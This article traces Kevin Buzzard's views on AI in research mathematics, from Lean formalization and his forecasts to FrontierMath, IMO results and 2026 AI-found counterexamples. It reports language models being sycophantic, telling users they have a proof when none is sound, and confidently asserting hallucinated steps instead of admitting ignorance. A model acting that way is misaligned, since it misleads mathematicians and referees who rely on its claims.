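# Kevin Buzzard's skepticism about AI and research mathematics

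## Who Kevin Buzzard is and what a computer-checked proof shows

Kevin Buzzard is a professor of pure mathematics at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of checking mathematical proofs by computer. He has also been one of the better-informed skeptics about AI in mathematics. Until late 2025 he argued that language models (AI systems trained to predict text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) wrote plausible but unreliable proofs, and that the hype went beyond the evidence. He changed his view in 2026, when AI systems solved open research problems. When someone announces a verified proof, though, he still asks exactly what the computer has checked.

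### From number theory to Lean

Buzzard works in algebraic number theory. He took his doctorate at Cambridge in 1995, according to a speaker's note from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), and later won the London Mathematical Society's Whitehead and Senior Berwick prizes, both listed in the notice for *Can AI do mathematics?*, his 2024 Stanford University public lecture. As a student he worked on some of the mathematics behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the magazine Plus reported. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. Buzzard points out in *Mathematics and the computer* that the statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, yet every known proof draws on elliptic curves, modular forms, Galois representations and other modern machinery.

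By his own account, Buzzard became disillusioned in 2017 with the way mathematicians do research, an unease he described to Plus as perhaps part of a "mathematical mid-life crisis". He gave his reasons in *Where is mathematics going?*, a lecture for the Simons Foundation (Buzzard, 2025). New papers in his area can run to 200 pages and cite a hundred others. Referees work unpaid and by convention are not expected to check every detail. Some of the missing steps are "known to the experts", but he pointed out that those experts will die. He still rated published papers as rarely incorrect, sometimes incomplete and (with a question mark) often not carefully refereed.

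Buzzard found his remedy through a talk that Thomas Hales gave at the Newton Institute in Cambridge in July 2017. Years earlier, a leading journal had told Hales that its referees could not completely certify his proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres. He had then spent 12 years with a team of more than 20 people getting a computer to check it. In the talk, Hales proposed a database of theorem statements in a language that computers can process. When someone asked which system he would use, he said Lean. Buzzard had never heard of it, he recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?* (2022), so he looked it up. Lean is a programming language and proof checker, written principally by Leonardo de Moura at Microsoft Research. It works on formal proofs, which are written in a computer language so exact that a program can check every step. Translating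 ordinary mathematics into such a language is called formalization.

Within months Buzzard had started the Xena Project, a Lean club for Imperial undergraduates. In *The rise of formalism in mathematics*, his lecture to the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians, he said the project's two aims were to teach students the software and to formalize parts of their curriculum. The students' definitions of objects such as matrices and subgroups went into mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, which human experts review.

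When Buzzard and a group of undergraduates formalized schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry, the algebraic geometers in his department were not impressed. So in 2019 he, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot formalized the definition of a perfectoid space, a notion for which Peter Scholze had just won a Fields Medal. In *Will computers prove theorems?*, Buzzard (2023) called this "partly a publicity stunt", since the three had proved no theorems about the things they defined. The stunt attracted young mathematicians who helped with the work, and in December 2020 Scholze challenged the Lean community to check a theorem of his and Dustin Clausen's. He doubted that anyone else would go through its technical details. Commelin and Adam Topaz led the team that finished checking it in July 2022.

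Buzzard's largest project is a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, funded by the British public research funders EPSRC and UKRI. Nobody doubts the theorem, and he told the Simons audience that the project's purpose is to force people to put the definitions of modern number theory into mathlib. In 2022 he estimated that the work would take hundreds of person-years. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has since produced its own formalization.

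### How a language model writes a proof, and how Lean checks one

A language model takes text and computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. When asked for a proof, it normally produces an informal one, written in ordinary mathematical prose. The procedure itself does not test whether a sentence is true.

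Buzzard (2024), in *Mathematical reasoning and the computer*, a survey for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, illustrated the consequences with two requests to ChatGPT. The first was for a proof that there are infinitely many primes. ChatGPT reproduced Euclid's argument, which is all over the internet, with little trouble. If you multiply the primes on any finite list and add 1, every prime factor of the result is missing from the list. The second was for a proof that infinitely many primes end in 7. This follows from a theorem of Dirichlet, but Buzzard knows of no elementary proof. ChatGPT adapted Euclid's argument by multiplying the primes on the list, multiplying by 10 and adding 7, then confidently asserted that the new number must have a prime factor ending in 7.

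It need not, because if the list holds only the prime 17, the recipe gives 177, which is 3 × 59. The output therefore had a true conclusion and a reasonable structure but a false step in the middle, much as a first-year undergraduate's attempt might. A false statement that a language model presents as true is called a hallucination. An exam answer containing one may lose a mark, but Buzzard wrote that a single hallucination in a long proof invalidates the whole argument.

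With Lean, a person or an AI system has to supply the argument in Lean's language, and the software then reduces it to the axioms of mathematics. Doing this by hand would be impractical. Buzzard told Quanta Magazine that expanding (x + y)² into x² + 2xy + y² takes about 20 lines from the axioms. Users therefore write small programs called tactics to assemble the tedious steps, so that a single command does the expansion. The kernel, Lean's small core program, then checks the finished proof and accepts or rejects it. A faulty tactic can waste a user's time, but it should not get a false theorem past the kernel.

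A bug in the kernel's logic-checking code could let a false proof through, and Lean has had at least one bug of this kind, called a soundness bug. Buzzard said in the survey that anyone can guard against this by writing a separate checker in another programming language and running it on another computer: "you can choose your level of paranoia". People have written such checkers. Lean (2026), the developers' own presentation, lists a reference kernel in C++ and independent ones in Rust and in Lean itself.

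In his March 2023 talk, Buzzard said that language models worked unaided but started "talking nonsense" beyond early undergraduate level, while proof checkers were extremely accurate but needed a human to guide them. A computer had written all of Lean's roughly 150-kilobyte proof about the primes ending in 7, but only by translating it from another proof checker, Metamath. Mario Carneiro had written both the Metamath proof and the translation program. The obvious next step was to have a language model write Lean code and have Lean reject invalid steps, which Meta and OpenAI had already tried on school-olympiad problems.

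### The statement and the proof

Buzzard likes to describe formalization as a puzzle game in which stating a theorem creates a level and proving it solves the level. Lean can certify that a player has solved the level, but even with a perfect checker, people still have to judge whether it was the right level. Mathematicians blur these two questions because they use the word "theorem" for both a statement alone and a statement with its proof.

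His neatest illustration is from November 2026, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. He wrote a short piece of Lean code that defines a statement under the name of Fermat's Last Theorem. In ordinary notation it reads:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This statement is false, although it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and Fermat's claim concerns only positive integers. If a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the two sides that should differ are equal. The code still compiles because at this stage Lean checks only that the expression makes sense, for example that there is a number on each side of the ≠ sign. But no proof of the statement will compile, because it would have to cover the case where a, b and c are all zero. Adding the condition that a, b and c are greater than zero fixes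 the statement.

This slip is fairly harmless, since anyone who tried to prove the statement would get stuck and find out why. A true statement that means something other than what was intended is more dangerous. Suppose a library mistakenly defined "prime" as "odd number greater than 1". The claim that infinitely many primes end in 7 would then have a trivial proof (17, 27, 37 and so on), and Lean would correctly accept it under that definition. Lean cannot check whether the definition matches what people mean by the word. In his Simons lecture, Buzzard said there are "no guardrails when making definitions". A language model that writes a false proof in Lean gets an error message, but it may get none for a wrong definition.

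A mathematician who knows Lean can check a short statement in familiar terms by eye, but statements in research mathematics are often harder to check. Xena gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, where a proposed Lean version of the statement alone rests on more than 10,000 lines of code outside mathlib. Another example is the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalized. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what that formal theorem means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups among them. He thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's code proved it. This is reasonable, because a garbled list of groups would very probably make the classification false, and then, as with the three zeros, no proof would exist.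 But this is an inference about what is likely, and Lean does not certify it. The same worry explains why the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how experts had vetted the statement in mathlib before it discusses the proof.

### What he predicted, 2021 to 2024

Buzzard was skeptical about machines doing mathematics by themselves, but he was enthusiastic from early on about machines that would help, and he usually expressed both views together. *What is the point of computers?* (Buzzard 2022), a paper he wrote in 2021 for the International Congress, contains the boldest of the early forecasts. In it he promised to "eat my hat" if within ten years a computer, "all by itself", proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. In parentheses he extended the bet to any open problem of interest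 to mainstream pure mathematicians. This made the forecast risky, because many such problems are far easier than the Riemann hypothesis. In a footnote he warned against predictions that reach beyond ten years, because computer science sometimes moves very quickly.

The next paragraph of the same paper lists things he did expect by about 2031. Computers would fill in the proofs of lemmas, point out counterexamples and suggest useful results, and researchers would search databases of theorems by meaning. In his slides at the congress itself, in July 2022, he asked whether computers would soon be better than humans at proving research-level theorems ("No") and whether they would soon be helping humans to prove them ("My guess: yes").

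He explained his doubts most clearly in a June 2022 interview with Quanta. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem had required new concepts, such as the modular form, that took people many years to clarify, and he was "not yet convinced" that computers could have comparable insights. He acknowledged that they might have more success in branches of mathematics where a brilliant combination of existing tools is enough. He also doubted that the methods behind superhuman chess and Go would work for mathematics. A program can learn Go by playing against itself because every game has a winner, but mathematics is a single-player game, and someone halfway through a proof often cannot tell whether the last hundred lines have brought them any closer to the end.

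The 2023 forecast is more modest than the 2021 bet. In *Will computers prove theorems?*, the abstract for his talk of 29 March 2023, Buzzard asked whether in ten years there would be a machine into which one could type the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, press a button and get out a correct proof. He answered, "My guess is no." The forecast covers one problem, runs to 2033, and is wrong only if a machine can produce the proof when its user supplies nothing but the statement. That last condition now has some importance because Levent Alpöge, who proved the hypothesis in November 2026, described himself as "working with Claude". *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his description. In the 2023 abstract, Buzzard also thought it "not out of the question" that by 2033 machines would give humans mathematical ideas and understand the state of the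 art, and he called himself cautiously optimistic.

On the slides, he said he had seen no evidence that current language models could have important mathematical ideas. He called an automatic proof of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a central open problem about elliptic curves, "complete science fiction", partly because even stating the conjecture requires the machinery that Wiles and Taylor built for Fermat's Last Theorem.

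Buzzard wrote the survey for the American Mathematical Society in 2023, and it appeared online in February 2024. When he posted a free copy in 2025, he added that it was "now rather out of date", so it should be read as evidence of what he thought in 2023. He judged that the AI systems of the time wrote code for proof checkers at the level of a strong schoolchild or an average first-year undergraduate. He said that nobody knows how far things will go.

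The survey also has examples of the kind of help he hoped for. In one, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a neural network to predict a whole-number property of knots from their geometric measurements, then examined the network to find which measurements mattered. Two Oxford mathematicians used this finding to make a conjecture, which turned out to be false, and then a second, which they proved. In another, Adam Wagner had a network modify graphs with 19 vertices until it found one that refuted a conjecture from 2010. Buzzard was careful about how much credit he gave the machines, and he recommended a rebuttal by Ernest Davis, who argued that ordinary statistics would probably have been enough for the knot work. Still, he concluded that if language models kept improving at their current rate, they too would one day play a role in research.

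By his Stanford lecture on 29 October 2024, he was treating the matter more as a question of timing. According to the abstract, computers had certainly not yet overtaken humans at proving new theorems, but the past few years had seen "an explosion of activity". Research mathematicians "can currently sleep easy -- but for how long?"

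## Why test scores and fluent proofs did not persuade him in 2024 and 2025

Less than two months after the Stanford lecture, OpenAI announced that its new language model, o3, had scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. Buzzard was shocked, and said so in *Can AI do maths yet?* (Buzzard, 2024), a Xena Project blog post dated 22 December 2024. Over the next ten months he explained, mostly on the same blog, why neither that score nor the olympiad medals that followed had convinced him that AI could do research.

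### A quarter of FrontierMath

FrontierMath belongs to the research group Epoch AI, which commissioned the problems from mathematicians and keeps nearly all of them private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem would take a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest would take days. A computer can mark every answer, which is often a whole number.

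Buzzard had seen only the five sample problems Epoch had published. Their answers were whole numbers such as 9,811 and 367,707, so a random guess would almost certainly fail. He could do two of the five, both in his own field, and he thought a typical smart undergraduate would struggle to do even one. Based on these samples, he had told the magazine *Science* that if a system could ace the set, "it's game over for mathematicians". He thought AI was then at or below undergraduate level and had expected the set to remain unsolved for a couple of years.

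By the time he wrote the post he was less impressed. Elliot Glazer of Epoch had said on Reddit that about a quarter of the problems were in the style of olympiad or undergraduate questions, so o3 might have solved those and little else. Buzzard could not tell, because he could see only the five sample problems, and none of them looked that easy to him. He said he would be surprised again when a system approached 50%, because it would then be solving problems at the level of the exams that American PhD students take before starting research.

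In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to some of the questions. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* recounts that Epoch AI apologised for not disclosing the funding at first. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had trained o3 on the questions. Buzzard accepted that Epoch had a good reason for secrecy, since a model can train on any public question and then repeat the answer, but he complained that nobody outside could do science on a private test of a private model. Outsiders also could not check the questions for mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version of the test that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

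Buzzard tried to create a better test himself. In *Think of a number* (Buzzard, 2025), he asked fellow number theorists for at least 20 problems beyond undergraduate level. He planned to give each AI company one attempt, announce its score, and later publish the questions. He received fifteen promising problems within days, then only one more. Some came without solutions, so he had to work them out himself. In *Think of a number: an update*, he wrote that the attempt had "basically failed" and noted that Epoch was offering $7,500 for each problem it accepted. He also conceded that his own set would have had the flaw that bothered him most, because its answers were numbers too.

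Research mathematicians mostly try to prove things, and a number can be much easier to guess than to prove. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first 1,000 odd numbers. The first few sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16, which are the squares, so anyone who trusts the pattern can answer 1,000,000 and get full marks without knowing why it holds, which a proof would have to show. FrontierMath problems are far harder than this, but Buzzard had heard of models getting some of them right with completely spurious reasoning. In a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, one contributor of problems wrote that the problems varied greatly in how guessable they were. Requiring numerical answers also excludes areas of mathematics whose questions do not end in a number.

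According to Buzzard, Epoch's argument for the format is practical. Epoch would have to pay experts to mark hundreds of proofs, while a computer can compare two lists of numbers in a fraction of a second. He accepted this argument, and in the update he still called FrontierMath the best thing available.

Buzzard lost patience in October 2025, when someone sent him results for Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, that counted a problem as solved if any one of many AI agents had got it right at least once. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a figure of this kind that Epoch reported for FrontierMath that month, 57% "solved at least once". Buzzard offered his own entry, a four-line Python program that prints 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. It eventually prints the right answer to every problem whose answer is a whole number, but it never indicates which number is the right one.

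The joke is a little unfair to the models, which did not get infinitely many guesses. A hundred random guesses at a six-digit number have about one chance in 9,000 of including it, so a system that finds it in a few tries has done some mathematics. But Buzzard was right that the count is of little use to someone who does not already know the answer. His objection does not apply to formal proofs, because Lean can identify the one correct attempt among many failures.

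Scores have since come close to the maximum. The record in Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, from 2025, was 29% on the main set and 10% on Tier 4. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 98% on Tier 4. Epoch now has a test much closer to what Buzzard wanted. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, asked five AI systems to prove or disprove, in Lean, 68 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. The change of format cannot explain the whole drop, because Bloom chose problems that no human had solved.

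### Contest medals

Buzzard's low opinion of AI proofs in December 2024 came partly from reading ChatGPT's answers to that month's Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. He found one adequate solution among the twelve problems and thought most of the others deserved one or two marks out of ten. A year later, Axiom's AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems on the next paper, according to the Lean FRO, which develops Lean.

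He was more impressed by the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. He called Google DeepMind's 2024 result the year's biggest success story and correctly predicted that machines would reach gold standard in 2025. The table draws on *AI at IMO 2025: a round-up* (Buzzard, 2025), with the 2024 timings taken from the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* and OpenAI's statement of its conditions from *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

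| Entry | Kind of proof | Problems solved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Formal: Lean, plus a separate geometry system | 4 of 6 | People translated the problems by hand; one solution took 19 seconds, the other three took three days in total |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Informal | 5 of 6 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours without tools; former contestants marked the answers |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Informal | 5 of 6 | DeepMind quoted the IMO president as confirming the result |
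| ByteDance, 2025 | Formal: Lean, plus a separate geometry system | 4 of 6, then 5 with extra attempts | Three days for the first four |
| Harmonic, 2025 | Formal: Lean, plus a separate geometry system | 5 of 6 | No account of how the system obtained the answers it then proved |

Only one of the six problems in 2025 began "Prove that"; the others asked contestants to determine a value. If a problem asks for the smallest real number with some property, a system could define c as the smallest such number and then prove in one line that c is the smallest such number, and Lean would accept the proof. Formal systems therefore usually rely on a second, informal system to suggest a value, and a person has to check that the statement the formal system proves answers the question.

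Graders hired by a company to mark informal entries may miss deductions that official markers would make, because the IMO does not publish its full marking scheme. The committee had also written no rules for machines, which in Buzzard's view let the companies "both set and mark their own homework". Gregor Dolinar, the IMO president, said the organisation could not validate what methods the companies used, how much computing was involved or whether humans had helped. Independent testers at MathArena found that the best publicly available models had not reached bronze.

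Buzzard's main objection, which would have applied even if the marking had been perfect, was that IMO problems are very different from research. They are hard, but they can be solved with school-level methods, and their setters know that a solution exists. Researchers often do not know whether the statement they are trying to prove is true, or whether the tools to prove it exist yet. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* described the difference as one between nine hours of work and nine years. Buzzard won an IMO gold medal at 18, but he considered himself a very long way then from the researcher he was at 30.

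He also argued that a year's work had improved the result by one point, since the 2024 system finished one point below the gold boundary and the 2025 systems finished exactly on it. This understates the change, because in 2024 people had to translate the problems and then wait up to three days for solutions, whereas a year later two general language models read the problems in English and, by OpenAI's account, finished within the exam's time limit. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a better reason for caution. It found that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already do. The sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved.

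Someone at Google had told the press that the medals suggested AI was less than a year from helping mathematicians solve open research problems. Buzzard called that extrapolation "completely unjustified". But Howlett (2026) reported in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that by February 2026 language models had helped to solve a number of minor longstanding problems, so the forecast came true with months to spare. Buzzard may still have been right that five school-level problems were poor evidence for it.

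### "I do not yet trust mathematics written by an LLM"

Buzzard made his fullest case in *Formal or not formal?* (Buzzard, 2025), posted on 22 October 2025. Journal editors had been telling him horror stories about a flood of papers written by language models. These papers looked more and more plausible on the surface, and some didn't mention the model. He thought referees had to read them with far more suspicion than papers written by humans.

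Human researchers are often stuck, but they hardly ever send a journal a proof they believe is wrong or incomplete. Language models are sycophantic. They tend to tell users what they hope to read, so a user who hopes for a proof will be told they have one. The honest reply to many research questions is "I don't know — indeed, nobody knows", but Buzzard complained that a model will confidently attempt an answer instead. This matters less with olympiad problems, because the techniques they need are all in the training data. New research is out of distribution (unlike anything in that data), so he expected models to make things up most there, and he had argued before that one hallucination breaks a proof.

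Earlier in the year, Buzzard had met a small example of models using the right formula but ignoring a condition attached to it. He asked four models for the dimension of a certain space of modular forms, of level Γ₀(5¹⁰⁰) and weight 3¹⁰⁰. The dimension is 0 when the weight is odd, and a messy formula gives it otherwise. Since 3¹⁰⁰ is odd, the answer is 0, but all four models applied the messy formula and got a gigantic number. A model might similarly take a theorem from a textbook and miss an assumption stated on page one.

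Buzzard put no figures on the argument, but a 500-step proof illustrates it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole proof is correct with probability p⁵⁰⁰. That is about 61% when p is 99.9% and under 1% when p is 99%.

Real errors come in clusters, so this calculation is wrong to treat them as independent. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 80% of problems, but misunderstands the other 20% and gets one step in twenty wrong on those. Its average reliability is still 99% per step, yet about 80% of its proofs are correct. A low average therefore doesn't rule out correct long proofs, but clustered errors make the wrong ones hard to spot, particularly if the checker is another model with the same misunderstanding. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, gives promising arguments to two or three other models and asks them to find the flaw.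 In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026), he says their objections save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive because their errors are not independent.

Checking and repair change the calculation much more. In the earlier example of 500 independent steps, each 99% reliable, the chance of a correct proof is under 1%. If a checker catches nine in ten errors and the model fixes each one caught, the effective reliability per step rises to 99.9% and the chance of a correct proof rises to 61%. With Lean as the checker, errors should only add time and computing. Even without repair, 500 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of including a correct proof, which Lean would identify.

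Buzzard doubted that a system which only predicts the next token would ever be fully accurate over 50 or more pages of new mathematics. He thought a language model joined to Lean was "far more plausible" than a language model alone. In his Simons slides, he had compared this to arithmetic, where a language model alone cannot reliably multiply two ten-digit numbers but can write a Python program that does.

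Later results suggest that he underestimated informal proofs, at least short ones. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, had 30 experts grade answers to ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Wrong answers earned negative marks, to discourage systems from submitting an answer when they had no proof. GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven, for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that academics had built on the same model, solved nine, for $1,888. But 12 pages is much shorter than 50, and one error can still invalidate a paper. Of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, three had a sign error, and Xena pointed out that none of those three had Lean code.

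### Two Erdős stories in one week

The October post appeared in the same week as an episode Buzzard called disgraceful, in which an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found existing papers that solved them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős problems, had marked these as open because he did not know of those papers. Searching the literature this well is useful, and mathematicians still use ChatGPT for it, but it is not the same as proving something new. Buzzard thought people were too ready to believe that models were doing original research, and wrote that "nothing close to it is happening right now".

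He welcomed the other story, which broke on the day he posted. Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon had resolved Erdős problem 707, which carried a $1,000 prize. Erdős had conjectured that every finite Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference, can be extended to a perfect difference set. In a perfect difference set, the differences leave every non-zero remainder exactly once when divided by a suitable number. Alexeev and Mixon showed that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} cannot be extended to such a set. They then learned that Marshall Hall had published a counterexample decades earlier, before Erdős posed the question.

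The humans had the mathematical ideas. ChatGPT wrote the formal proof in Lean, which neither author knew how to write, and Lean checked it. One lemma says, in effect, that a finite set has an even number of elements if they can all be paired off. Getting ChatGPT to prove it was a "multi-day struggle" that ended in 250 lines of code, according to a passage from their paper in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025).

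Within two months, AI systems were doing more of the work. In a guest post on Buzzard's blog, *Formalization of Erdős problems* (Alexeev, 2025), Alexeev described giving several open problems to Harmonic's system Aristotle one Friday night and waking to an email saying that it had solved problem 124, with a proof in Lean. Erdős had probably meant to ask something harder, and the original version of the conjecture still appeared to be open. Even so, Aristotle had settled a question that Erdős had listed as open, which is at least close to what Buzzard had said was not happening.

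### The missing definitions

Buzzard did not think Lean was ready for research either. A theorem must be stated in Lean before a system can prove it there. He had been going through recent issues of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, to see which definitions Lean would need to state the main theorems. The missing ones included Calabi–Yau varieties, algebraic stacks, automorphic representations and Tate–Shafarevich groups. Graduate students use these every day, and he wrote that no theorem prover had definitions for them.

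Erdős problems largely avoid this difficulty, because many of them need only elementary notions that mathlib already has. By Alexeev's count, about 240 of the 1,100 or so problems on Bloom's site had formal statements. Even these statements contained errors more often than he had expected. In problem 480, for example, someone had written m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0, and Aristotle disproved the faulty version.

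Writing definitions is slow, and Buzzard did not see who would do it. Universities reward researchers for new proofs and give them little credit for formalizing old material. Christian Szegedy and colleagues at the company Math, Inc. wanted AI to write the definitions, but Buzzard thought the code models then produced was poor, and Lean would not catch a wrong definition. He said his group at Imperial would write the definitions by hand until someone found a better way.

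The practical half of this objection became outdated sooner than Buzzard expected. In his 2026 post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, he recalled that formalizing global class field theory, a large body of early twentieth-century number theory, had "seemed like a fantasy" in 2025. In June 2026, an OpenAI model formalized the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, along with the parts of class field theory required for this. The worry about quality remains. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to check their reasoning against Lean as they go, and argue that this will take a far larger library than now exists, built well enough for people to use. In a review of their post, *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, Alonso (2026) lists projects including the Annals Challenge, an effort hosted by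 Imperial to state the theorems of the *Annals* in Lean without proving them.

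## The 2026 results that changed his view

In October 2025, Buzzard wrote that language models were doing nothing close to original research. Seven months later, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture, and by late November he had seen three more results that he would have thought far-fetched a year earlier.

### The unit distance conjecture

A square grid of n points with carefully chosen spacing has many pairs of points exactly one unit apart. With a spacing of 1/5, every point far enough from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance 1, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4² and the coordinates can change sign or swap places. Finer grids do better still, and the number of pairs slowly outgrows any fixed multiple of n. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement of points does much better: for every exponent c greater than 1, the number of pairs stays below nᶜ once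 n is large enough.

OpenAI announced the disproof on 20 May 2026. It showed that, for some fixed c above 1, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least nᶜ such pairs. According to OpenAI's account in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026), the model was general-purpose, not designed for mathematics. It built its counterexample from a deep theorem in number theory that Golod and Shafarevich had proved in the 1960s. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* classes the result as a new application of known techniques. Buzzard had allowed for that kind of success in 2022, but the result is much harder to reconcile with what he wrote in October 2025.

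The proof was informal, and OpenAI published it with testimonies from mathematicians who had checked it. Buzzard wrote in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that he knew many of them and trusted a few. His first question was whether anyone had formalized the counterexample, and nobody had.

Six days later he heard from Mike Freedman, a Fields medallist and chief science officer of the company Logical Intelligence. Its system had formalized the whole AI-written paper. Buzzard and his postdoc Thomas Browning looked at the code and found that it proved the counterexample by assuming the Golod–Shafarevich theorem. Nobody doubts that theorem, but its proof takes more than 100 pages and needs large parts of global class field theory, which Lean did not have.

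On 26 June Boris Alexeev, who by then worked at OpenAI, announced a formal proof that assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. The previous autumn, he and Mixon had spent days working with ChatGPT to prove one small lemma. For the new proof he steered OpenAI's new model Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines of code in three weeks. Mathlib had taken nine years to reach 2.3 million. Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, since a malicious Lean file can execute commands on the computer that compiles it. He found that some of the code was horrible and some decent, and that it did prove hard theorems about number fields. He wrote that this was perhaps when "the penny really dropped" and he saw that large AI-written developments of mathematics were inevitable.

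Buzzard singles out the formalization, which came five weeks after the disproof. That fits his priorities, but the informal proof was already correct. Anyone who followed his October rule of not trusting a language model's prose would have doubted a true result for those five weeks.

### A question of Grothendieck's

The next counterexample was in an area Buzzard cared about more. In an ordinary group with n elements, combining any element with itself n times gives the identity. A group scheme is the algebraic geometer's version of a group, defined by polynomial equations, and a finite one also has an order n. Alexander Grothendieck asked in the 1960s whether the same rule holds for all finite group schemes, or in the jargon, whether n always "kills" them. Pierre Deligne proved that it does when the group scheme is commutative. Buzzard had once spent a week on the general question.

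On 11 July a correspondent told him that Sol had found a counterexample, and sent a 12-page PDF. Buzzard replied that he was not reading AI-generated informal mathematics and asked for the whole argument in Lean. Four hours later Anthropic's model Fable had formalized it in 1,076 lines. Buzzard scanned the file for anything that might delete his files, then compiled it successfully on his laptop. He also checked that the statement used only concepts from mathlib and asserted that a counterexample exists. All of this took him under five minutes, after which he knew that some group scheme of order 4 is not killed by 4.

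This check followed the policy of *Formal or not formal?* and took him very little time, because mathlib already had Hopf algebras, the algebraic objects used to state the question. Nobody can yet state the Hodge conjecture in mathlib, so a reader could not do the same check for it in an afternoon.

He also had another reason for refusing the prose. Shortly before, he had given Fable and ChatGPT some classic papers on finite flat group schemes and had them write an exposition for his Fermat project. Buzzard, a professional number theorist, read it through and noticed nothing wrong. He then passed it to a team called Logos, whose AI tool found an explicit counterexample to one of the exposition's claims. The models had garbled a standard construction in decades-old material, where, by Buzzard's "out of distribution" argument, they should have been least likely to make mistakes.

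When the Grothendieck counterexample came up at lunch at Imperial, a colleague said that finding it so easily only showed that people had not thought about the problem for long enough. Buzzard attributed this to denial. The colleague was partly right, since Buzzard himself called the example far easier than the Erdős one. But the length of a proof is a poor guide to how hard it was to find. Schneier on Security notes that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another old problem settled by AI in 2026, was quick to check but hard to pick out from a huge number of possibilities.

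The result also bears on his 2021 promise to eat his hat, since a question of Grothendieck's is surely among the open problems the bet covered. The only remaining doubt is whether Sol answered it "all by itself", as the bet required, which depends on how much help it had from the person using it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

When a stranger emailed Buzzard about an "End-to-end Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem", he took the sender for a crank. A week later he learned that the email had come from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude completed the formalization in 11 days, proving 30,300 theorems and using about 29,500 of them in the final proof. Anthropic announced the formalization on 4 September.

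Anthropic asked him to look at the code, but his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not make any claims about its work until he had seen the code compile, so it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. On that machine, the 13.4 million lines took nearly 20 times as long to compile as mathlib. He also ran a program called comparator, which checks that the theorem proved is the theorem stated, and he reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof "checks out".

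The formal proof follows a 1995 exposition of the argument by Wiles and Taylor. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the cases where the exponent is 4, which Fermat proved himself, or an odd prime. Anthropic's argument works for primes from 17 upwards. The smaller odd primes are all "regular", as is every odd prime below 37, and a human team had already formalized the theorem for regular primes.

Buzzard thought mathematicians had learned "essentially nothing" about Fermat's Last Theorem from all this. He had already been 99.9% sure of the proof, and most number theorists were even surer. He was impressed instead by the evidence about autoformalization, or formalization by AI. A swarm of AI agents had worked through thousands of pages of literature in less than two weeks, a job he had once estimated would take hundreds of person-years. He expected machines to start formalizing new research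 as people produced it.

Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his own five-year grant of £1 million. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* roughly estimated that the run's output of about six billion tokens would cost $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model. That figure excludes staff and is a poor guide to the cost of running an internal model, but it suggests that Anthropic may have spent less than the grant.

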